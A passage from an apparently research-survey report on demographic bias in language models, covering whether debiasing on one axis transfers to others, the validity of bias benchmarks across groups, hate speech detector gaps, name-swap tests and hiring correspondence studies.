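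Erasing one direction may not be enough when there are more than two groups. If the vectors for Black, white and Asian people were the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, erasing the direction from Black to white would put those two groups in the same place but leave the Asian corner 0.87 away from both. Removing all the differences would take two directions, and in general k groups can need k − 1. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced word pairs with sets of three or more words, such as the names of several religions, and removed several directions at once.

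Chand and colleagues used a single direction for each axis. They built the race direction from pairs such as "Black person" and "White person", but the race items in their test also cover other groups, including Hispanic people. A correction built this way would probably help those groups less, even if it worked perfectly for Black and white people.

### Four techniques on ten models

Chand and colleagues corrected ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They tested them on StereoSet, which covers gender, race, religion and profession. Each item has an opening sentence, such as one saying that a neighbour is Hispanic, and three possible continuations: a stereotype, a sentence that goes against the stereotype, and an irrelevant sentence. The coherence score is the percentage of items where the model finds a relevant continuation more probable than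 the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage where it finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies coherence by the lack of stereotyping:

ICAT = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

Chand and colleagues applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one of four categories each time, for a total of 160 experiments. They scored each corrected model in all four categories, for 640 evaluations. The ICAT score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments. Scores for untargeted categories declined significantly in 31.5% of 480 tests. Chand and colleagues don't report how many of those 480 improved significantly, so the balance of benefit and harm is unclear.

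Some of the harm is lost coherence. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT score of 72. If a correction lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78, ICAT falls to 70.2, which counts as harm even though the model stereotypes less. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. On average, ICAT for profession fell about as much when the techniques targeted profession (3.16 points) as when they targeted race (3.20 points). This suggests that the damage is general and probably doesn't come mainly from links between race and profession.

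The techniques also often failed at their main job.

| Technique | What it does | Runs where the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Changes some of the model's parameters | 72.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Adds an instruction to avoid the bias | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | Erases the direction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Erases the direction in the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |

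Only BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score more often than not, and it was trained on StereoSet examples, which may have helped it on this test. Most of the corrections in the other three rows failed, so those rows are weak evidence about how a successful correction on one axis affects another.

Among untargeted categories, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest declines. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn about religion from texts that also discuss ethnicity and gender roles, so changing one affects the others. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that StereoSet has 78 religion items compared with 976 for race. One changed answer therefore moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and 0.1 for race.

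### Strengthening neurons instead of erasing directions

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and amplified part of the model. They asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills and whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at problem-solving than another. They estimated how much each neuron (a single unit of the network) contributed to the expected answers. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they selected 384 of its neurons (0.17%) and doubled their activity whenever the model was in use.

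Pan and colleagues tested transfer by selecting neurons using questions about one axis and applying them to StereoSet items about another. The table shows ICAT scores for the 3-billion-parameter model, with a control from a related experiment in which they amplified randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons amplified | Gender items | Race items | Religion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 |
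| Random | 71.1 | 76.0 | 67.6 |
| From gender questions | 84.0 | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| From race questions | 85.5 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| From religion questions | 83.5 | 78.3 | 68.4 |

Transfer to gender was strong. Neurons found with race questions worked slightly better on gender than those found with gender questions, and random neurons did almost nothing. On race, the other two sets produced less than half the improvement of the race set. On religion, random neurons produced most of the improvement, so the religion results are poor evidence of transfer.

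Amplifying only the neurons that all three sets of questions picked out gave a religion score of 64.2, lower than the random control's. Pan and colleagues describe knowledge of bias as "partially shared but not universally salient".

Some overlap among the three sets of neurons is likely because the questions for each axis differ only in the words for the axis, so the sets may partly consist of neurons that respond to the phrasing. The benefit on gender items would still be real, since StereoSet items look nothing like the questions. But the three sets cannot be treated as independent discoveries of the same mechanism.

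The cross-axis test used only one model. Pan and colleagues applied their full method, with neurons from all three axes, to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same type of StereoSet score rose from 73.5 to 83.0 for gender but fell from 74.4 to 72.1 for race and from 74.5 to 71.1 for religion.

### Seven categories left out of training

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more axes in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. Their method finds a model's associations by having it complete sentences, then builds sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic word. Further training makes the model's predictions more alike within each set. They treated three English and two French models for gender and race bias together, then tested them on all nine CrowS-Pairs categories. All five models are small and old by current standards.

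A score of 50 is ideal on CrowS-Pairs, since it means that the model has no overall preference for stereotypes or their opposites. Averaging the distance from 50 across the five models gives these results:

| Category | Targeted? | Distance before | Distance after | Models that moved closer to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | 5.1 | 2.1 | 4 of 5 |
| Race | Yes | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Religion | No | 17.3 | 10.2 | 5 of 5 |
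| Socioeconomic status | No | 11.3 | 7.6 | 4 of 5 |
| Age | No | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Disability | No | 14.9 | 12.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Sexual orientation | No | 15.9 | 14.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Nationality | No | 8.4 | 8.7 | 2 of 5 |
| Physical appearance | No | 7.6 | 8.1 | 3 of 5 |

In the untargeted categories, 26 of 35 scores moved closer to 50, about the same proportion as in the targeted ones (7 of 10). But the average distance from 50 fell by only about a fifth in untargeted categories, compared with about half in targeted ones. Some scores also got much worse. One French model's disability score rose from 62.1 to 77.3, so a team that had corrected it for gender and race would have made it considerably more biased about disability without knowing.

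CrowS-Pairs has no coherence score, and a model that guesses at random gets about 50, which is also the ideal score. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models losing language ability. Lan and colleagues checked the models' general language skills and found little change, with the average for one English model going from 79.2 to 79.1. But they trained that model further on each language task before testing it, which could have restored any ability it had lost.

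### Teaching a procedure

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures for language models. In one, the model identifies the stereotype, imagines a person who contradicts it and describes that person in detail. They applied the procedures in three ways. Show puts the instructions in the prompt, Train trains the model further on 500 worked examples, and in Revise, the model answers and then applies the steps to its own answer.

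None of the steps refers to a particular group, so they should in principle work on any axis. Raj and colleagues tested this by training a model with 8 billion parameters on gender examples alone and measuring its bias on other axes. All five procedures reduced bias on those axes. The paper gives the largest reduction as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another. These are very different amounts, because the uncorrected model was 8.3 points from neutral on StereoSet, and 14.8% of that is only 1.2 points.

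It is also doubtful how much of this comes from the gender examples. In the main experiments, which drew on examples from nine axes, Raj and colleagues compared Train with no correction on three models and six measures. Of the 18 differences, two were improvements, one was a decline, and 15 were too uncertain to show whether Train helped or hurt. Revise had a much larger effect. On CrowS-Pairs, it brought the 8-billion-parameter model 11.8 points closer to neutral without any training, and 15.0 points closer when combined with Train.

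The basic Revise prompt is an instruction to find and remove any stereotypes, so Revise on its own isn't built for one demographic axis. If a model trained on gender examples then revises its answers about religion, it may simply be following that general instruction. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that what the model learned about gender carries over to religion.

A general instruction can still have very different effects across axes. Raj and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model complete sentences about how people regarded someone from a particular group. An automatic classifier then labeled each of 500 completions per group as negative or not.

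| Group | No correction | Show | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Women | 3.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Men | 6.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Gay | 34.2% | 2.6% | 16.2% |
| Straight | 36.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% |

Show greatly reduced negative completions overall, but the average gap within the three pairs stayed at 9 points. The racial gap shrank from 22 points to 8 and reversed direction, while the gap between gay and straight people grew from 2 points to 15. Revise reduced the average gap to about 3 points, but it made completions about both women and men more negative. The instructions were the same for every group, but the model's starting point and how strongly each group's name affected its completions differed.

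In another open-ended test, with 50 prompts, Train and Revise together reduced harmful content from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6. The score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and a model that avoids the question will look unprejudiced on every demographic axis.

### Why the findings disagree

Chand and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used the same type of StereoSet item and the same combined score, so the choice of benchmark can't explain the whole disagreement. The more important difference is how they changed the models. Erasing a direction removes everything that lies along it, including information the model needs for ordinary sentences. Pan and colleagues' comparison with BiasEdit shows how serious such damage can be. Before any correction, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% on a four-option multiple-choice science test. After BiasEdit corrected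 it for race, it scored 25.2%, about the same as guessing. With the amplified neurons, it scored 53.5%. Damage as large as BiasEdit's would lower coherence in every category, however race and religion are related inside the model.

The studies also used different models. Seven of the ten that Chand and colleagues used hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so telling them to treat all genders equally was unlikely to have much effect. Raj and colleagues used only models that had been trained to follow instructions, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

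Lan and colleagues' results have another plausible explanation. Their method trains a model to make similar predictions for sentences that differ only in a demographic word, and CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of such sentences. A model could do better in every category by giving less weight to demographic words in short sentences like these. This would look like transfer between axes, but it might not affect how the model summarises a medical record or ranks job applications.

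Making a model less sensitive to identity isn't always desirable, either. Lan and colleagues point out that a model should rate Christians as more likely than followers of other religions to be in a church. Pan and colleagues ran a test that checks whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Amplifying the neurons raised the test's two scores from 24 to 33 and from 23 to 47, which suggests that their method doesn't work by making the model ignore identity.

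### An experiment to separate the explanations

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) show how to check whether a bias correction still works when the task format changes. They trained models to give balanced answers to questions such as whether women or men often struggle to repay loans. They then used the models for prediction tasks such as deciding from a description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

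In one model, the gap between the probabilities of the stereotypical answer and its opposite fell from 56 points to 6. But after further training on the income task, the gap between how often it predicted high incomes for men and for women fell only from 30.8 points to 30.3, partly because the income data contains a large gender gap, which the model learns during that training. Across three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 results improved, mostly by small amounts. A near-perfect score on questions about stereotypes therefore doesn't guarantee much change in a model's decisions.

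Arzaghi and colleagues corrected and tested only for gender. Extending their design to other axes would help settle the disagreement. A researcher could make two versions of one model, correcting one for gender by erasing a direction and the other by teaching a procedure, and adjust the strength until both remove the same amount of gender bias. The researcher could then test both versions on race, age and disability, first with the kind of item used in training and then with a different task, such as assessing loan applications.

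Each correction also needs a placebo. For erasure, this could be erasing a random direction of the same size. For the procedure, it could be training on examples that follow the same three steps but have no social content, such as correcting the assumption that one brand of battery always lasts longer. Results on the untargeted axes should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| What the correction changed | Familiar items | New task | Placebo |
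|---|---|---|---|
| How the model handles stereotypes in general | Better | Better | Little effect |
| How it answers one type of item | Better | Little change | About as good as the real correction |
| Its general fluency | Scores drift towards chance | Worse | About as harmful as the real correction |

The tests should also include questions where the text gives the answer. A model that has learned to avoid answering will get these wrong, even if its bias score is perfect. Pan and colleagues used random neurons, and Arzaghi and colleagues changed the task. Both are parts of this design, but none of the five studies combines them.

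### Different models, different weak axes

A correction's effect on other axes also depends on how biased the model was beforehand, which varies a great deal. In Pan and colleagues' results, ranking the axes by StereoSet score before correction gives opposite orders for two models.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 | 80.0 | 59.5 |

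A developer who tested only for gender bias would work on Llama and leave Gemma alone, though Gemma's religion score is almost as bad as Llama's gender score. Gemma's exact religion score is uncertain because the test has only 78 religion items, but the gap between its gender and religion scores is too large to dismiss as noise.

Anyone can download the parameters of the models in these experiments, the largest of which has 70 billion. Erasing directions, amplifying neurons and further training on a researcher's own machines all require access to the parameters, which the companies behind the strongest models don't give to outsiders. Show and Revise need only a prompt, so outside researchers could test them on the leading commercial models, one axis at a time.

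## Whether bias tests keep their meaning when the group changes

Testing a model on several demographic axes is informative only if the scores mean the same thing on each. Psychologists face this problem with tests of ability and personality. They say a test has "construct validity" if it measures the construct it claims to measure, which is something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intelligence or a language model's prejudice. Measurement invariance further requires that the test measure the construct in the same way for every group.

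*Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models tests designed for people, quotes the psychometrician William Meredith's definition of invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

For a test to keep its meaning across groups, people with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In a bias test, the same model answers every time, and "group" means the group the questions are about. If a model is equally prejudiced against women and Asian people, its scores for both should have the same distribution.

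### A gap that comes from the items alone

Suppose a test asks a model whether it agrees that a group is bad at driving and, separately, that the group is bad at maths. Both are familiar stereotypes about women, but only the first is a stereotype about Asian people. Suppose also that the model agrees with any familiar stereotype 30% of the time, whichever group it concerns, and with any other insult 5% of the time, and that its two answers are independent.

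| | Women | Asian people |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with "bad at driving" | 30% | 30% |
| Agrees with "bad at maths" | 30% | 5% |
| Average score | 30% | 17.5% |
| Agrees with neither | 49% | 66.5% |
| Agrees with both | 9% | 1.5% |

The model is equally likely to stereotype both groups, so the 12.5-point gap comes entirely from the test items. If its answers matched real stereotypes about Asian people 50% of the time, their score would still be only 27.5%, and the test would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

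Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the classical check for it requires first matching the groups on the underlying trait. For a bias test, that would take an independent measure of the model's prejudice, which is what the test was supposed to provide. Replacing the maths item with a real stereotype about Asian people, such as the perpetual foreigner, makes the test more valid for them. But the two groups then have different questions, so comparing their results requires an argument that the stereotypes are equally strong.

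*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that some cross-cultural researchers consider strict invariance an excessive condition for comparing groups. A weaker version, metric invariance, lets an item's baseline differ between groups but requires agreement with the item to change equally with the trait in each group. The maths item fails even this weaker test, because agreement with it would stay at 5% however prejudiced the model became against Asian people.

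### Sixteen stereotypes and 24 groups

The stereotype test in *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has this problem on a large scale. Wang criticises it for including "Asians should not be in the STEM fields". The test has three sentences for each of 16 stereotypes and inserts each of 24 groups into every sentence, making 1,152 prompts. The groups cover race, gender, sexual orientation, nationality, age, religion, disability and wealth. A model answers each prompt 25 times, and the model's bias score is the share of answers that agree with the sentence.

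Half of the groups, including men and white people, serve as a sensible control because the designers judged that none of the 16 stereotypes applied to them. But for the other 12 groups, the score counts agreement as bias even when the sentence matches no stereotype anyone holds.

The scores are hard to interpret. With ordinary instructions, for example, GPT-4 never agreed that "Homosexuals have HIV", but its agreement score was 0.17 for the same sentence about women and 0.35 for men. Read literally, these scores would mean that GPT-4 was more biased against men than against women or gay people. *DecodingTrust* suggests that developers had trained the models to be careful about certain groups and topics. Some men do have HIV, so agreement may also reflect a literal reading of the sentence. The zero for gay people doesn't show whether the model is free of the prejudice or has only learned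 to reject that sentence.

Counting agreement is also a weak measure because language models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, or with neither. On questionnaires written for people, someone who agrees with a statement usually disagrees with its opposite. *GYROval* cites evidence that scores on forward and reversed statements have correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 for humans and +0.61 to +0.81 for language models. Subtracting a model's agreement about men from its agreement about women, sentence by sentence, would remove some of this effect and make better use of the contrast groups.

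Items written separately for each group can fail too. Many of the debiasing results in the previous section come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) calls scores on these and other benchmarks fragile. It cites findings that many benchmark items express no clear stereotype and that different bias measures give conflicting results for the same model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) also cites work that found little agreement between bias benchmarks.

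### Loans and dates

Wang's other main example doesn't use stereotypes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, including whether to approve a loan, an adoption or an organ transplant and whether to go on a date. They varied each person's age (nine values from 20 to 100), gender (three) and race (five), which gave 9,450 prompts. A score of zero means the model treats a group the same as the reference person, a 60-year-old white man. If he gets a yes half the time, a score of +1 means the group gets a yes 73% of the time.

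Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found similar preferences for younger people, women and African Americans in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when the prompts stated these attributes.

The test treats every difference as discrimination, which is reasonable for loans. Wang objects that it isn't reasonable for dating, where people may well care about age and gender. The 70 decisions also include approving someone's enlistment, and few people would want an army to treat applicants of 20 and 100 alike. Tamkin and colleagues noticed that age doesn't fit every template, and removed those about children and students to avoid phrases like "a 90-year-old child". But they were checking whether the sentences made sense, which doesn't show that equal treatment would be reasonable.

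Only two of the 70 questions concern dating, so they hardly affect the averages. If the age score were −2 on those two and −0.5 on the rest, dropping them would move the average from −0.54 to −0.50. The mistake matters more when someone uses zero as a target. One of the most effective corrections Tamkin and colleagues tested was to tell the model to decide as though it had never seen the person's protected characteristics. That instruction makes sense for a mortgage decision but is strange for one about dating.

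The analysis estimates a separate effect for each race and gender but fits a single slope for age, so it can miss bias against both the youngest and the oldest people.

### Detectors trained on abuse of one group

Researchers use hate speech detectors to estimate how much abuse each group receives. If a detector recognises abuse of Muslims better than abuse of women, the estimates for the two groups will differ even when both receive the same amount of abuse.

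In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech in English posts, with a separate detector for each of ten target groups. They tested each detector on posts attacking its own group and on posts attacking the others. They scored the detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the hateful posts and seldom flags harmless ones. F1 was often above 70 out of 100 when the training and test posts attacked the same group, and often below 40 when they attacked different groups.

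Detectors transferred best within an axis. Those trained on racial or religious abuse did particularly badly on abuse about gender and sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, possibly because people who post abuse often conflate the two, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. The vocabulary also differs by group. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of antisemitic posts, and "bathroom" of posts attacking LGBTQ+ people.

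Some theorists argue that abuse of white people or men is a different kind of speech because it has no history of oppression behind it. Yoder and colleagues found that the demographic axis affected the language more than the group's dominance did. Detectors lost less accuracy when moved between marginalised and dominant groups than when moved between axes. Removing abuse of dominant groups significantly improved results on two of seven datasets, but so did removing abuse of other groups chosen as controls. The comparison isn't quite even, because the collection of posts attacking marginalised groups was 21 times larger and covered all three axes. A detector trained on it had examples of racial, religious and sexist abuse before it was tested on posts about white people, Christians and men. It did well on those posts, which fits the view that the axis matters most, but the extra data may have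 helped. The study has no results for age or disability.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Current language models are trained on abuse of every kind, so recent studies mostly test finished detectors. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, has F1 scores of 89.6 on religion, 85.1 on disability, 84.2 on gender and 83.4 on race. These gaps are far smaller than those Yoder and colleagues found, but the recent studies aren't direct replications because they don't train on one group and test on another. The texts come from *HateBench*, for which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 samples written by language models about 34 groups. Because the texts differ from group to group, the lower score on race may mean that Llama Guard is worse at recognising racism or that the texts about race are harder to classify.

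Errors in the other direction, where a detector flags harmless text, can be much larger. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Google's Perspective detector on texts from newer models. Among texts about gay people, the detector correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, some of which were praise. Only 15% of the flagged texts were hateful, so counting flags would badly misstate how much abuse gay people receive.

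Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, separated the effect of the detector from the effect of the test items. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and filled each with the same seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A group's excess miss rate is how often the detector misses hateful sentences about that group, minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates.

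All four language models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. But two of them missed hateful sentences more often when the sentences were about women, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. The 2021 HateCheck paper found a similar gap in older detectors. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it explained its answer by denying that the sentence attacked a group or by treating it as personal dislike, yet it recognised an attack on a protected group when the same template named someone else.

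Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Much of the gap in false alarms between groups, by contrast, came from the test items, as in the two-item example. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups.

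Changing only the group named in a test sentence can change more than the target. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore be less clear evidence of group hatred, even though HateCheck labels both versions hateful. This can't explain every miss, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening," but it makes the size of the gap harder to interpret.

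### What a swapped name holds fixed

Tests that swap a name or pronoun assume that a person's group can change while everything else about them stays the same. One of Tamkin and colleagues' prompts describes a 30-year-old accountant with a few years of experience who would be a junior employee. Changing "white" to "Black" leaves the applicant believable, but changing 30 to 90 creates someone with a very unusual career. A model that reacts to the change in age may be responding to the implied life story as well as to age itself.

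The assumption also limits what a swap can find. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants from top universities and 20% of the rest, whatever their race. If half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants went to top universities, the model recommends 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Swapping the race on each application changes no recommendations, so the test finds no gap. This shows that the model ignores the stated race, but it can't show whether relying so heavily on the university is fair, because the test holds education fixed and unequal access to education may be part of the discrimination.

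Names mix race with gender, and a model may also not pick up the intended signal. When Tamkin and colleagues used names instead of stating race and gender, the preferences by race became much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. They found no equivalent of a name for age, so both versions of the test gave it as a number. Comparing the age and race scores in the version with names therefore means comparing a stated attribute with an implied one.

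| Axis | What a tester can swap in English | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Pronoun, first name or stated gender | A name may also suggest race |
| Race | Name or stated race | A name also suggests gender, and perhaps class |
| Age | A number | The meaning of the person's experience |
| Sexual orientation | A label or a partner's gender | The text reveals a relationship |
| Disability | A label or a description, such as using a wheelchair | Practical needs, which differ between disabilities |

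To test for disability bias, a tester has to add information to one of the two texts being compared. Adding "has no disability" to the other doesn't make the two texts equivalent, because few people describe themselves that way. A result for wheelchair users is also weak evidence about people with dyslexia.

### When the groups should get different answers

A swap test also assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), led by the same Wang who criticised the two benchmarks, found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models make this assumption. The paper introduces eight tests in which half of the 2,000 questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. In one legal question, a shop bans headwear and the model has to say which the shop could stop an applicant from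 wearing, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the right answer is the cap.

The main score, difference awareness, uses only questions where the groups should be treated differently, and is the share of these on which the model picks the right group. A second score also counts unwarranted distinctions, which the model makes when it should treat the groups equally. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of correct and unwarranted ones. A model that always chose a group, and chose correctly whenever there was a correct choice, would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

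Of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks, but they rarely scored above 75% on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse. Some models had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it after being given this instruction. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart but no better at recognising differences.

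Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated four of the tests with newer models in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026). They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy has the model decide whether group membership matters in the situation before answering. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna. The last two columns are derived from the paper's overall accuracy figures.

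| Test | Right when a distinction is due: direct answer | Two steps | Right when equal treatment is due: direct answer | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful | 17% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 27% | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Affirmative action by occupation | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 96% | 65% |

The two steps helped the model on the first two tests with almost no downside. On the other two, they mostly made it more likely to distinguish between groups, including when it shouldn't have. Part of the gain came from the wording of the instructions, which explain a principle about helping the least advantaged. On the first test, that explanation alone raised the score from 17% to 30%. Simply asking GPT-5.6-Luna to remove bias from its answers lowered its difference awareness on all four tests, to 1% on the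 first.

The correct answers depend on values as well as facts. Someone who opposes affirmative action will reject much of the third test, and Wang, Phan and colleagues expect users to choose the tests whose values they share. The scores also combine questions about race, gender, religion and other axes, so they don't show whether models are worse at recognising relevant differences on some axes than on others.

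### Uses that survive

Generic tests take little work to build, since a language model can write the templates and a program can fill them in. They can include neglected groups that nobody has written a benchmark for. Using the same items for every group also makes some comparisons possible. Wang and Song could isolate the detectors' treatment of women only because the other six groups appeared in identical sentences, and separate benchmarks for sexism and racism would not have shown it.

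Despite this criticism, these tests remain sound where equal treatment is clearly right, as in credit decisions or moderating the same insult across groups. They can also be used as a first search for unexpected gaps, as long as someone reads the test items before interpreting the results.

Comparing one group's scores over time is also fairly safe. If retraining cuts the model's agreement with real stereotypes from 30% to 10% in the two-item example and doesn't change its other answers, the score for women falls from 30% to 10% and the score for Asian people falls from 17.5% to 7.5%. Both scores move in the right direction, but the retraining didn't help women twice as much, because agreement with real stereotypes fell equally for both groups.

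Ranking groups by how prejudiced a model is against them requires evidence of invariance, which the stereotype templates lack. Declaring a model fair requires further evidence, because test items shared across groups leave out anything specific to one group. Wang and Song found no clear evidence that abuse against disabled people is missed more often than abuse against other groups, but their result covers only insults that fit any group. Their shared templates couldn't include an accusation that someone is faking a disability to get a parking space, because that sentence makes no sense when applied to the other six groups.

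## Hiring experiments and studies of prejudice in people

Testing a language model by swapping the name in a prompt borrows from the correspondence study, a method social scientists have used on employers for decades. Researchers invent job applicants with equivalent qualifications and randomly give each one a signal of group membership, such as a name or a date of birth. The researchers then send the applications to real vacancies and compare how often each group gets a callback, meaning an interview invitation or another positive reply. The employers don't know they are taking part, so they have no reason to hide a preference.

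*Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviews 69 experiments and describes a typical result from British secretarial jobs in 1990. Employers called back 45% of non-disabled applicants and 29% of wheelchair users. The callback ratio is 29/45 = 0.64, so wheelchair users were 36% less likely to get a callback. In algorithmic fairness terms, the statistical parity difference is −16 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference is the same, because the researchers designed every applicant to be capable of the job. The two measures match only if every applicant was in fact capable, which is easier to ensure on some demographic axes than on others.

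### From race to other axes

Researchers originally sent pairs of actors to interview for the same job, but small differences in how the actors behaved could affect the result. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made written applications the standard with a 2004 study of race in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names such as Emily and Greg got about 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

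Hiring experiments on disability date back to at least 1973, when Farina and Felner sent one young man to 32 job interviews in Connecticut. At half of them he said he had spent the past nine months travelling, and at the other half he said he had spent them in a mental hospital. He got four job offers as a traveller and two as a former patient, far too few to rule out chance. Schwitter and colleagues found that such field tests became noticeably more common from 2015, probably because online applications made them easier to run.

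Race is still the most studied characteristic in hiring experiments. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) combined 306 experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which used more than 900,000 fictitious applications. Of these, 143 concerned race or national origin, 72 concerned gender or motherhood, and 91 concerned eight other characteristics. The final version of this analysis appeared in 2023, and IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* gives its averages. A ratio of 1 in the table means equal treatment.

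| Axis | Callback ratio in the 2021 version (95% interval) | Callbacks in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.90) | 41% fewer |
| Age | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.69) | 34% fewer |
| Race and national origin | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 29% fewer |
| Sexual orientation | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.03), without outliers | 30% fewer |
| Gender | 1.07 (1.02 to 1.11), without outliers | About equal, slightly favouring women |

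Disabled and older applicants clearly get fewer callbacks, but how they rank against other groups is less certain than the averages suggest. The 2021 interval for disability runs from 10% to 65% fewer callbacks, which easily includes the estimate for race. Removing one outlying experiment changed the estimate for physical disability from 46% fewer callbacks to 25%.

Hiring discrimination can vary more within a demographic axis than between axes. According to IZA World of Labor, applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent get 41% fewer callbacks than the majority, the same as the average for applicants with disabilities. Northern and Western Europeans applying in another country get about 19% fewer.

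Gender discrimination in hiring mostly cancels out in the average because employers tend to favour men for jobs such as carpenter and truck driver, and women for jobs such as nurse. Lippens and colleagues calculated that a future experiment could plausibly find a ratio from 0.65 to 1.69. An auditor who decided from the average that gender needs no checking would miss sizeable gaps in both directions.

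A larger synthesis shows that results for one axis also vary between markets. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,928 results from hiring and rental housing on five axes, not including age. Their main model implies that the ratio of positive replies is about 14% lower in hiring than in housing for racial and ethnic minorities, but about 54% higher in hiring for people from disadvantaged social backgrounds. One plausible explanation for the class result is that landlords worry about unpaid rent and treat class as a sign of that risk.

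Devos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between hiring and housing for disability, gender or sexual orientation. For disability, this is weak evidence that the two markets are similar, because only 187 of the results concern it. The model's uncertainty range for disabled people's ratio runs from roughly half as high in hiring as in housing to a quarter higher.

### What a signal tells an employer besides the group

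A researcher can reuse the procedure for a new axis but needs a new signal to show employers which group an applicant belongs to. A first name, the usual signal for race, is imperfect because it can suggest class as well as race and gender. Some distinctively Black American names are more common in families with less education, so an employer who rejects an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to her race, her presumed class or both. Names cause a similar problem for religion, because a name that suggests an applicant is Muslim usually suggests an ethnic background too.

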